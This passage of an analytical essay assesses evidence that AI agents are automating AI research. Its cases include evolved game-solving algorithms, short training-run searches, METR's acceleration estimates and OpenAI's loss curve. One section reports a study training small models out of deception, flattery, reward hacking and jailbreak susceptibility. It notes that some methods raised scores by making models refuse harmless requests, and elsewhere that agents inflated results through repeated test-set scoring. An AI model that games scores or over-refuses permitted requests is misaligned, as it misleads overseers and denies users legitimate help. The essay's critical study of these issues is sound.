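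Pro² Agent makes such tests part of its search. It changes one thing at a time, a second agent rejects edits that mix in unrelated changes, and the system undoes any change that improves the score by less than a set target. This makes it much easier to tell which change helped, but only in one competition and alongside the agent's earlier changes. A component that passes could be useless on other data or in a solution that starts from a stronger model.

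## Generated losses, learning rules and training recipes

A Kaggle solution is tied to one dataset, so it is hard to tell whether any of it would be useful elsewhere. A loss function or learning rule is easier to test because other people can use it in their own training runs. DiscoPOP (2024), by Lu, Holt and colleagues, was an early attempt to generate a loss function. A language model proposed losses for preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot on pairs of better and worse answers, and the best one blended two existing losses. Later systems edit much larger parts of the training process. The value of their gains depends mostly on whether the gains carry over to new problems, larger models and longer runs.

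### Two algorithms that learn to play games

*Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to rewrite two algorithms for games with hidden information, such as poker.

The first, counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), plays against itself and keeps a running total of regret, the amount a player would have gained by acting differently. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock and loses a point to paper. Scissors would have won a point, so its regret is 2. Paper would have tied, so its regret is 1. The usual rule, regret matching, then plays each action in proportion to its positive total regret, so here it plays scissors two thirds of the time and paper one third. In poker, CFR does this separately for every situation a player can tell apart, and gives more weight to situations that chance and the other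 players are likely to bring about. The strategy in any one round may be poor, so CFR returns the average strategy over many rounds.

The second algorithm, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), trains a population of strategies. In each round it chooses a mixture of the existing strategies, works out the best reply to that mixture, and adds the reply to the population. The choice of mixture can determine whether the reply is new. In rock-paper-scissors, if the population contains "always rock" and "always paper", the best reply to an even mixture is paper, which is already there. If the mixture puts all its weight on paper, the stronger of the two, the best reply is scissors, which is new.

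AlphaEvolve could rewrite how CFR accumulates regrets, turns them into a strategy, and averages the strategies. In PSRO, it could rewrite the rule that picks the training mixture and the rule that picks the final mixture. The search started from CFR+, a well-known improvement on CFR, and from PSRO with an even mixture.

The scorer ran each candidate on four small games, which were three-player Kuhn poker, two-player Leduc poker, four-card Goofspiel (a bidding game) and Liar's Dice with five-sided dice. After 1,000 rounds of CFR or 100 of PSRO, it measured exploitability, the average amount a player could gain by switching to a best reply, which is zero at an equilibrium. The program calculated exploitability exactly, so luck could not inflate the winner's score, but the search could still overfit the winner to these four games.

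### The evolved rule and what people kept of it

VAD-CFR, the evolved version of CFR, had lower exploitability than seven human-designed baselines on 15 of 18 games and ranked in the top three on the rest. Four of the 18 games were used to discover the algorithm, so it led on at least 11 of the 14 unseen games.

Li and colleagues then removed one part of VAD-CFR at a time. The table shows their logarithmic scores converted to multiples of the full algorithm's exploitability, averaged over the middle half of the games.

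| Part removed | Discovery games | Unseen games |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustment for volatile regrets | 7 times higher | 1.07 times higher |
| Boost to new regrets | 9 times | 1.6 times |
| Prediction of the next regret | 11 million times | 8 times |
| Unequal discounting of positive and negative regrets | 16,000 times | 12 times |
| Delay before averaging starts | 180,000 times | 100 times |

The volatility adjustment, which gave VAD-CFR its name, hardly matters on unseen games. Li and colleagues kept only the last three parts and called the result WOP-CFR. It was about six times as exploitable as VAD-CFR on the discovery games but 24% less exploitable on the unseen ones. Results on the unseen games had helped show which parts could be dropped, so the comparison on those games is not a clean held-out test.

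Written out, WOP-CFR's way of accumulating regret is short:

$$R_t = d\,R_{t-1} + r_t, \qquad d = \begin{cases} \dfrac{t^{1.5}}{t^{1.5}+1} & \text{if } R_{t-1} \ge 0,\\[2ex] \dfrac{t^{-0.1}}{t^{-0.1}+1} & \text{if } R_{t-1} < 0,\end{cases}$$

where $r_t$ is the new regret in round $t$. At round 100, the rule keeps 99.9% of a positive total but only 39% of a negative one, so an action that did badly in the past can return quickly. Li and colleagues call this discounting extreme. But Discounted CFR, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm published in 2019, uses the same formula with recommended exponents of 1.5 and 0, which keeps 50% of a negative total. It also weights later rounds by $t^2$ in the average, as WOP-CFR does. The prediction step resembles an existing method called predictive CFR+, and the original CFR+ already had an optional delay before averaging. WOP-CFR therefore looks like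 a good new combination of known parts.

The delay also suits the length of the test. Averaging starts after round 500, halfway through the 1,000 rounds that the scorer ran. A run stopped after 400 rounds would have no average strategy, and one of 100,000 rounds might need a quite different delay.

The PSRO search gave a similar result. The evolved version and a version that people simplified both ranked in the top three on all 18 games and led on 12. The simplified version compares each strategy's payoff with the plain average over the population, whereas ordinary regret matching uses the payoff of the current mixture. On unseen games, the simplified version was about 13% less exploitable than the evolved one.

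These are good results for a single search run, and the baselines were specialist methods. However, most of the unseen games were larger or slightly changed versions of the discovery games, and only Blotto and Battleship came from new families. All the unseen games had fewer than 350,000 distinguishable situations, far fewer than full-scale poker.

### Ideas from papers in scientific software

Li and colleagues confined the search to a few functions. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that can rewrite a whole program. It uses a tree search to decide which version to edit next, and people can add a research idea to the prompt.

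One task was batch integration of data on gene activity in single cells. Measurements from different laboratories differ partly because of equipment and procedures, and a batch-integration method is meant to remove these technical differences while keeping real ones between cell types. A public leaderboard compared 15 such methods on six datasets with 1.7 million cells. Google's team ran the search on a separate dataset and kept the leaderboard's data for the final test.

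With no advice, the search produced a program that was similar to ComBat, the best published method on the leaderboard, and scored higher. The team then had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarise the papers for nine published methods and started a search from each summary. Eight of the nine resulting programs beat the published version of the same method. Next, the team asked for a combination of each pair of methods from a pool of 11, and took further ideas from two Google research assistants.

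| Source of the idea | Programs | Above the best published method |
|---|---|---|
| One method, or no advice | 11 | 6 |
| Combination of two methods | 55 | 29 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 9 | 4 |
| AI co-scientist | 12 | 1 |

That makes 40 of 87. The best program scored 14% higher than ComBat. It was a version of BBKNN, which links each cell to its nearest neighbours in every batch, but it applied ComBat's correction before looking for neighbours. The team added the same correction to the published BBKNN program, which also improved, so the gain came from combining two known methods and not from an accident of the generated code. Many of the 40 are closely related, since 29 are pairings from the same pool. The programs still improved on the original methods after the team had optimised those methods' settings, so tuning does not explain the gains.

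The second well-known result concerns forecasts of US hospital admissions for COVID-19. The baseline was an ensemble from the CDC, the country's public health agency, that combines forecasts from dozens of expert teams. Google's system used the preceding six weeks of data to choose a new model for each period. Over the 2024–25 season, the system's average error was 26, compared with 29 for the ensemble.

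The claim that 14 models beat the ensemble comes from a different and much smaller test, with three forecast dates. Ten of the 14 combined two existing models, typically a stable one based on past seasons or recent trends and a more responsive one. Both tests were retrospective, whereas the human teams had submitted their forecasts live. The season-long result is fairly strong evidence that the system can build a competitive forecaster, but three dates in one winter are little evidence of whether any of the 14 would beat the ensemble the next winter.

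### Five-minute experiments on a language model

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a small program called autoresearch that lets an agent improve the training of a language model. Jeddi, Le and colleagues (2026), in *GEAR*, describe the loop:

1. The agent edits one file, which contains the network, the optimiser and all the training settings.
2. The program trains the network for five minutes on one H100 GPU.
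3. A fixed scorer measures bits per byte on text that the network has not seen. This is the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of the text using the network's predictions, so lower is better.
4. If the score improved, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it goes back to the previous version.

Karpathy's agent can't change the data or the scorer. Fortune (2026) reports that it ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Together, they cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11%. The gain is useful, and it shows that at least some of the changes weren't just lucky results on one small network.

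Karpathy's loop discards every edit that doesn't help immediately. GEAR instead keeps a small population of programs, including the best one, one that uses little memory and one that takes a different approach. It sometimes transfers an idea from one program to another. In one variant, the agent can also rewrite the rules of the search. Jeddi and colleagues ran Karpathy's loop and three variants of GEAR for 100 experiments each, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the agent.

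| Search | Bits per byte after 100 experiments |
|---|---|
| Karpathy's loop | 0.98232 |
| GEAR, rules in the prompt | 0.98001 |
| GEAR, rules in code | 0.97914 |
| GEAR, rules the agent can rewrite | 0.97658 |

One chain of edits shows how keeping old programs can help. Early in the last run, the agent added a ninth layer to the network, and the score got worse. Later it found that halving the batch (the amount of text processed between updates) helped. Smaller batches give the network more updates in five minutes, and with them the ninth and tenth layers improved the score. Karpathy's loop also got nine layers to work eventually, but failed twice with ten.

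The best GEAR variant leads by 0.6%, and each search ran only once. All four runs started from the same code, but the gains that Jeddi and colleagues list for each stage imply starting scores from 0.9964 to 0.9980. If that spread is noise, it is more than half as large as the weakest GEAR variant's lead over Karpathy's loop.

*Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested GEAR against other search systems on nine goals, such as a smaller network or faster training, with ten-minute runs. GEAR came first with GPT-6 Astra but fourth of seven with Claude Opus 5. A simple sequential search, which keeps one program and its full history of attempts, came second with both models. This agrees with the earlier evidence that seeing previous attempts helps more than elaborate rules for choosing among them.

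### Racing to a fixed score

Other benchmarks set a target for model quality and measure how quickly a program reaches it. They build on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small GPT-2-style model to a set loss as fast as possible. People have lowered the record many times with published changes. A 2025 benchmark tested whether agents could reproduce those changes, and the agents of that time struggled even with detailed hints. NanoGPT Bench (2026), from the company Intology, tests whether agents can find speed-ups of their own.

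*Auto-Research Arena* includes a similar race to get below 1.05 bits per byte on an A100 GPU. The reference program took 600 seconds. Sequential search with Claude Opus 5 found a program that took 210 seconds. A conventional tuning program, which could only adjust a predefined list of settings, reduced the time to 510 seconds. The agents' advantage therefore came largely from changes outside that list.

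Some of those changes altered the network's structure. To make the network smaller, agents stored one block of layers and applied it eight times, with separate learned numbers controlling how strongly it acted at each depth. Researchers have studied such looped networks for years, and Chen, Ge and colleagues consider the separate controls a variation on recent work. The agents' smallest network that met the quality limit had 13.2 million parameters, down from 50.3 million, compared with 26.4 million for the tuning program's smallest.

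### How a short-run gain disappears

A change can speed up the start of training and still lead to a worse model. Suppose that the loss after $t$ minutes is

$$L_{\text{old}}(t) = 2.9 + \frac{20}{t}, \qquad L_{\text{new}}(t) = 3.0 + \frac{10}{t}.$$

After ten minutes, the new recipe has a loss of 4.0, well below the old recipe's 4.9. Both are at 3.1 after 100 minutes, and after ten hours the old recipe is ahead, at 2.93 against 3.02. A ten-minute test mostly measures how fast the loss falls early on (the second term). In a long run, the level at which the loss settles (the first term) matters more. A smaller network often has this pattern because it processes text faster but has less capacity to learn from it.

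Chen, Ge and colleagues took six programs that agents had found using ten-minute runs and trained them for an hour. The third column shows how much less of the targeted resource each program had used after 30 minutes than the reference program needed to reach the same score.

| Goal of the search | Search system | Saving at 30 minutes | Bits per byte at 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference program | – | – | 0.9295 |
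| Less training time | Sequential search | 28.5% | 0.9662 |
| Less training time | AutoScientists | 34.5% | 0.9647 |
| Less text | GEAR | 43.3% | 0.9478 |
| Less text | Sequential search | 34.4% | 0.9765 |
| Fewer updates | AutoScientists | 30.1% | 0.9409 |
| Fewer updates | Sequential search | 39.6% | 0.9365 |

All six finished behind the reference program, mainly because of the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the network's weights. Large steps make fast progress at first but keep overshooting, so most recipes shrink them towards the end, which brings a quick final improvement. GEAR's program had shrunk its steps to 2% of their full size after about 27 minutes, and the AutoScientists program for faster training had shrunk them to zero after about 24, so both could learn little or nothing after that.

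The same mechanism probably exaggerates the savings at 30 minutes. By then GEAR's program had had its final improvement. If the reference program spread its schedule over the whole hour, as seems likely, it was still taking large steps. A fairer test would give the reference program a 30-minute schedule too.

The ideas were more durable than the programs. Chen, Ge and colleagues collected the agents' discoveries and ran a new search that combined and modified them, this time training each candidate for an hour. The resulting program reached 0.9112 bits per byte, compared with 0.9295 for the reference, with the same number of parameters. It also had a 2.8% lower training loss for the same computation. But this search had optimised for hour-long runs, so the result doesn't show how the program would perform in a run of several days.

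Short training runs are often the only evidence. In *Closed-Loop LLM Discovery of Non-Standard Channel Priors in Vision Models* (2026), Uzun, Ignatov and Timofte had a language model choose the layer widths of image classifiers. Only 20 of its 220 programs were valid. The best accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 25.0% to 31.1%, but every network trained for only one pass through the data. Fully trained networks score far higher, so the experiment mainly shows which layer widths help a network learn quickly at the start of training.

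Long training runs are expensive, so it would help to predict which changes will still work in them. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave language models records of past training experiments and asked them to predict the results of new ones. On the Qwen3 pretraining project, giving the model records from three other pretraining projects shrank the gap between the change it picked and the best one available by 78%, compared with giving it no records.

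### Collecting ideas from 28 researchers

The studies so far used existing programs as baselines. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, also asked people to propose methods for the same tasks. The aim was to train small open models (two to seven billion parameters) out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training.

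Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. They could change the loss, the training data and nearly everything else, but couldn't use a stronger model's answers as training data. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The agents shared their results and typically tried 150 to 200 methods per behaviour.

For the human baseline, the data company Surge AI recruited 28 people with at least a year of technical work in AI safety and a paper on one of the ten behaviours. Each spent up to eight hours on an idea and described the training objective, the data sources and how to generate the data. They could use AI assistants to find papers and write up the proposal, but the concept had to be their own. A second expert checked each proposal and could correct it, ask for changes or reject it. This produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten behaviours.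 The study's team then implemented each idea, trained the model with three random seeds and scored it on the same benchmarks as the agents' methods. The recruited researchers never saw a score and could not revise their ideas.

The score starts from the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closes on each benchmark:

$$c = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}.$$

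The final score is the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks, so it is 0 if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and slightly worsens a third gets 0, although its arithmetic mean would be about 53%. A method that significantly damages the model's general ability also gets 0. These rules are sensible for finding safe improvements, but they put someone with a single attempt at a disadvantage, because an agent that scores 0 can find the benchmark responsible and fix the problem.

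### How the agents' methods compared

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours. According to charts in the paper's first version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), the agents closed 67% of the gap on jailbreaks, while the best human idea closed 10%. On flattery, the figures were 26% and 12%. On reward hacking and social bias, all nine human ideas scored zero. People did best on deception, where their top idea closed at least 51% of the gap, compared with 82% for the agents.

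Anthropic's summary of the study gives 85% for the agents and 20% for humans on deception. The 20% is apparently the average result for human ideas, since the paper's chart compares the agents' best methods with the average human proposal. This comparison makes the difference look much larger than comparing the best of each would.

Even the comparison between the best agent score and the best human score is unequal, because the agents' score is the highest of about 150 noisy scores and the human score is the highest of one to seven. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge this and the researchers' lack of feedback. The agents led from the start only on reward hacking and needed between 2.8 and 14.5 hours to overtake the best human idea on the other six behaviours, which suggests that iteration mattered more than better first ideas. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers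 earned $150 an hour.

The agents' winning method against deception records what the model says without pressure, then trains it to give the same answer under pressure. Because a model trained only this way might learn to contradict everything, the method adds pairs of prompts that are identical except that one contains a true statement and the other a false one. It trains the model to accept the true statement and correct the false one. The general approach came from earlier papers, as it did for most of the agents' methods. Of their methods against flattery, 98% trained the model on its own unflattering answers, a variation on a published technique.

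The agents did about as well in 30 new searches that each began with one of the human proposals as in 30 searches where they chose their own direction. Agents given a human proposal could abandon it, and both groups had read the same literature.

In a separate test on flattery, the loss mattered more than the data. Agents limited to standard fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy example answers, closed at most 6% of the gap, whether they took the examples from public datasets or constructed their own. Agents that could also use a loss that trains the model to match the word probabilities of a frozen copy of itself closed 18.7%, and agents with no restrictions closed 26.4%. Each figure comes from a single search, but the differences are large.

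### New tests and larger models

The gains carried over to new tests better than those in many earlier studies. On all ten behaviours, the agents' top method improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the team selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger and generally reduced bad behaviour in Petri, an automated audit that tests the model in difficult conversations.

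The variety of benchmarks seems to be the reason. When the agents worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in the data that a model processes), their method closed 71% of the gap on it. The same method closed 2% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and widened it by 12% on a third. In a larger test on jailbreaks, some methods raised their score by making the model refuse harmless requests too.

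There is also no sign that the last part of the search, from mid-ranked methods to the winner, made the model safer. In the deception audit, where lower scores are safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the agents' ranking scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. The exact pattern is uncertain because the audit covered only four methods per behaviour.

All these models are small compared with commercial ones. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, also tested a method on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4. The project's agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only the unreliable labels of a weaker one. On a scale where 0 matches the weak model and 1 matches training on correct labels, they reached 0.97, while two researchers who spent a week tuning four published methods got 0.23. The agents could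 score predictions on the test set as often as they liked, so selection probably inflated the 0.97. The team tried two of the ideas on new data, and one worked on both mathematics and code while the other worked only on mathematics. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the best configuration gained half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that the method needed clearer signals from the base model than it got there.

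Chen, Wen and Kirchner had more success at that scale with a narrower task. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 and let the agent change only the training data. In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 datasets. The best, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap on the audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But the agent chose the dataset using that same audit, and Anthropic trained the released model for a much wider range of purposes.

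## What these experiments measure about automated AI research

Claude Sonnet 5's search for training data was close to a job that AI companies pay researchers to do. Most of the other experiments were further from it. To get from "an agent's method beat a baseline" to "AI research is being automated", a forecaster needs five premises:

1. The baseline is strong, so beating it takes more than routine tuning.
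2. The gain is real and shows up again on data that played no part in the search.
3. The task resembles research, including the parts where nobody knows in advance what to try.
4. AI can also do the rest of the work, such as choosing a problem, judging proposals and noticing that an experiment has gone wrong.
5. Faster work leads to faster progress in the field as a whole.

Comparisons such as TabArena test whether the baseline is strong, and DiscoBench's hidden datasets test whether a gain is real. OMEGA is weak evidence on both points because the baseline it beat was a plain random forest and it held out no datasets. MLE-bench sets a tougher standard by comparing agents with human competitors, but much of the work it tests is engineering. Goldie and colleagues criticise research benchmarks in general for this, because an agent that has to write a whole codebase mostly demonstrates software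 skills. The study of automated alignment researchers came closer to real research because the agents could change almost everything about the training. But people still picked the ten behaviours and built the scorer, so the study doesn't show whether AI could do the rest of the work. Showing whether faster work leads to faster progress would require data on whole laboratories.

If a premise fails, the experiment is not evidence for or against automation. DirectionalForest, for example, would be a poor idea regardless of how many researchers AI companies had already replaced.

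### How much one fast step speeds up a project

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and agents can do 30 days' worth of it ten times faster. Those 30 days shrink to 3 and the other 70 stay as they are, so the project takes 73 days and runs about 1.4 times as fast. In general, if agents speed up a share $f$ of the work by a factor $s$, the overall speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}.$$

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law.

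| Share of the work sped up | Ten times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

If agents do only 30% of the work, getting better at it hardly changes the overall speed-up. The usual reply is that their share of the work will grow. If agents first write the code, then also run the experiments and later interpret them, the overall speed-up can rise from 1.4x to 5.3x without the agents getting faster at any task. This is a fair reply, but it makes the forecast depend on tasks that agents can't yet do.

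The formula also assumes that people keep doing the same mix of tasks, but they could do more of the tasks that now take less time. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. Suppose coding used to take a third of a researcher's time. If each project needs a fixed amount of code, an eightfold speed-up in coding makes the researcher 1.4 times as productive. If researchers still spend a third of their time on code, and the extra code can partly replace other work, a standard economic model implies that they become $8^{1/3}$ times, or twice, as productive. Thomas Kwa of METR, which evaluates AI models, makes a similar argument in METR's *Notes* and concludes that coding agents alone plausibly make Anthropic's researchers more than twice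 as productive.

### Baselines and human hours

A win over a fixed baseline is easy to measure, and anyone can repeat the test. But the test is misleading when its score leaves out something people care about. METR found that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes by recent agents that passed a well-known benchmark's automatic tests. A fixed baseline also becomes outdated, as the random forest has.

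In public contests such as the NanoGPT speedrun, the record to beat changes over time. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 autonomous runs by 18 models on a version of the speedrun that focuses on optimisers. The best run, by Claude Fable 5, closed 81.7% of the gap to the target, and Claude Opus 5 came second with 53.6%. The published scores imply a scale from about 3,290 down to 2,600, presumably counted in training steps. Claude Fable 5 reached 3,010 after a day and 2,726 in a run of 8.7 days, so about half of its improvement came after the first 24 hours. Many of the experiments in earlier sections stopped well before that.

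According to a summary by 4o4-ai, METR warns in a note on what the speedrun can show that the models' training data may have included the relevant ideas, that the public record leaves out failed attempts, and that training a 124-million-parameter network may differ a lot from training a frontier model.

Other experiments measure how many hours of expert work an agent can match. RE-Bench, which Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR published in 2024, has seven tasks in machine-learning engineering, such as speeding up a program that runs on a GPU. The team collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 human experts. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the people. With eight hours, people were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents made quick progress and then stalled, so which group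 scored higher depended on the time allowed.

Those agents are now two years old, and METR has since used the RE-Bench tasks in a broader measure, the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. If an agent succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks, its horizon is four hours. The horizon had been doubling about every seven months when the paper came out.

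Time horizons put very different tasks on one scale, but the scale is hard to extend to the newest models, because METR has to find tasks they fail at and then pay skilled people to spend days on them. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research needs, and that measuring those skills has become more difficult. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used to base its forecasts on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call the weaknesses of that method huge, partly because nobody knows what horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

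### Compute-equivalent gain

For a new training method, the most useful yardstick is probably the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which one would have to increase the computing power of the old method to match the new one:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{compute the old method needs to reach a given score}}{\text{compute the new method needs to reach it}}.$$

If the old recipe needs 200 GPU-hours to reach a score and the new one needs 100, the gain is a factor of 2. Karpathy's agent cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11%, which is a gain of 1.12 on the same hardware.

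*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) measured such gains for six years of published human work. The study combined training recipes from different years with public datasets from different years and compared the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Between 2019 and 2025, better data gave a gain of 12.0 and better recipes a gain of 3.7. An agent that may change only the optimiser or the loss is therefore working on the recipe, which contributed less than data, at least at the small scale of this study.

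Compute-equivalent gain is appealing because companies know what computing power costs, but it depends on how long the recipes are trained. In the previous section's hypothetical example, the old recipe had a loss of $2.9 + 20/t$ after $t$ minutes, and the new one had a loss of $3.0 + 10/t$. The new recipe reaches 4.0 in ten minutes and the old one needs 18, so the gain is 1.8. At 100 minutes the gain is 1, and at ten hours it is about 0.3, since the old recipe gets to the same loss in under three hours. A gain measured only in five-minute runs may therefore not hold for longer ones.

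### Peer review of generated papers

None of these measures covers the choice of research question or the writing of the paper. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that proposes ideas, discards those too close to published work, runs the experiments with a tree search, and writes and reviews a manuscript. The team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025 with the organisers' consent. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI, but not which ones.

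One paper got scores of 6, 7 and 6, and the organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it if the team had not withdrawn it, as it had planned to do from the start. The other two fell short of acceptance. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the team judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. One success in three is not clearly worse than the average human submission to the workshop, because if each paper had a 70% chance of acceptance, one or none would get in about 22% of the time.

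The test covers more of the research process than any benchmark discussed so far, although people still filtered the ideas and outputs at each stage and picked the three papers. Its weakness is that reviewers judge whether a paper is sound and interesting, usually without running the code, and a paper can be both without helping anyone to build a better model. (The successful one reported a negative result, which was what the workshop wanted.)

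Lu and colleagues also built an automated reviewer and used it to show that newer language models write better papers. It predicts conference decisions about as accurately as human reviewers agree with one another. On papers from after the model's training cutoff, balanced accuracy was 66% for both. But the automated reviewer errs toward accepting papers, while human reviewers err toward rejecting them. It accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, while the human reviewers accepted 17% of the papers that a second group rejected. It may still rank papers sensibly, but its rating of a paper as close to acceptance deserves some suspicion.

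### Judging proposals before anyone runs them

A system can try a thousand classifiers because each takes seconds to score, but a large training run can take months, so someone has to choose which ideas to test at that scale. The AI Scientist's automated reviewer judges finished papers, which already include results. Judging a proposal is harder because it requires predicting the results. In the pretraining experiments by Wang, Liu and colleagues, records of earlier projects made language models much better at such predictions.

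Suppose a laboratory has eight proposals and picks one through a knockout tournament of pairwise comparisons. The best proposal has to win three times. If the judge picks the better of two proposals 80% of the time, the best one wins the tournament 51% of the time. It wins 22% of the time if the judge is 60% accurate, and 12.5% of the time if the judge chooses at random.

Such skill is also hard to measure, because experts have to label every pair of proposals and chance strongly affects scores on a small test. On a test of 100 pairs, random guessing would get at least 60 right about 3% of the time. If ten systems all guessed at random, at least one would score that high about a quarter of the time.

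Agents can sometimes do without good judgement when experiments are quick. In the alignment study, most of the 150 to 200 methods they tried per behaviour failed, but they still beat the human-designed baselines because each attempt took half an hour. Poor judgement would matter much more in a decision about next year's largest training run.

### Speed-ups measured inside a laboratory

The most direct way to find out whether AI is speeding up AI research is to study a company that uses AI to do that research. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, where it held about fifteen interviews and had access to internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between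 March 2024 and October 2025.

The public part of the case is a trend that METR measured in Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but its reasons are mostly secret because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change.

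In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why a doubling of overall progress would imply a far larger effect on the researchers themselves. Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

1. Progress comes from more computing power and from methods that use it better. If AI speeds up only the methods, they have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. (The factor is 3 if methods supplied half of the earlier growth, and 2.5 if they supplied two thirds.)
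2. Better methods in turn need both research labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and the experiments get no extra computing power, labour has to rise by the square of the target. Allowing for uncertainty in the first step, Cotra squares 2 to 3 and gets 4 to 9.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, which pushes the figure to around 10.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12-fold, which fits surprisingly well, but such reports are poor evidence. In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected to a staff survey because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved enormously since then, but people may still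 misjudge their own speed.

Another possible explanation for the faster progress is that models across the industry started to improve faster in September 2024, when the first reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI finds that the best scores on its index have since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason. In a second analysis, Epoch AI lists several changes that came at about the same time, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer. One of four measures, in which models get only five attempts and no tools, showed no acceleration.

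The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that the 2024 jump came mostly from OpenAI's models. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor about a year later, so METR may have measured the same one-off gain from reinforcement learning. Nobody credited coding agents with the first jump, because they were not good enough at the time. METR grants that other factors probably contributed in late 2025 and attributes only the continuing acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check that distinction, since it depends on the redacted evidence.

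Even a confirmed speed-up in research would be weak evidence about the quality of AI-designed algorithms. An agent can save researchers a great deal of time by writing test code, restarting crashed runs and plotting results, even if people come up with all the ideas.

### The pretraining-loss record

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released a different kind of evidence, the pretraining loss of the company's models (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). This loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each word or word fragment that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of 0.25 has a loss of −ln 0.25, or about 1.39.

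Cotra and Denain analysed the results for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Until early 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. From February 2026 it fell by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. The probability that the typical model assigns to the correct continuation used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by 17%. Standard scaling laws would predict a slowdown, because each further reduction in loss takes a larger increase in computing power than the one before.

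So something changed in how OpenAI trains its models, but the curve can't show whether AI caused it. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the default explanation should be an ordinary one. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president described the model that appeared around the bend in the curve as two years of research coming to fruition at once. A backlog of human ideas, applied together with computing power that had gone unused for pretraining, would produce the same bend. A larger share of code in the training data would also lower the loss without any new algorithm, since the held-out sample is code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions two further worries, a change in how the models split text into fragments and the small size of the sample, but doubts that the acceleration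 is an artefact.

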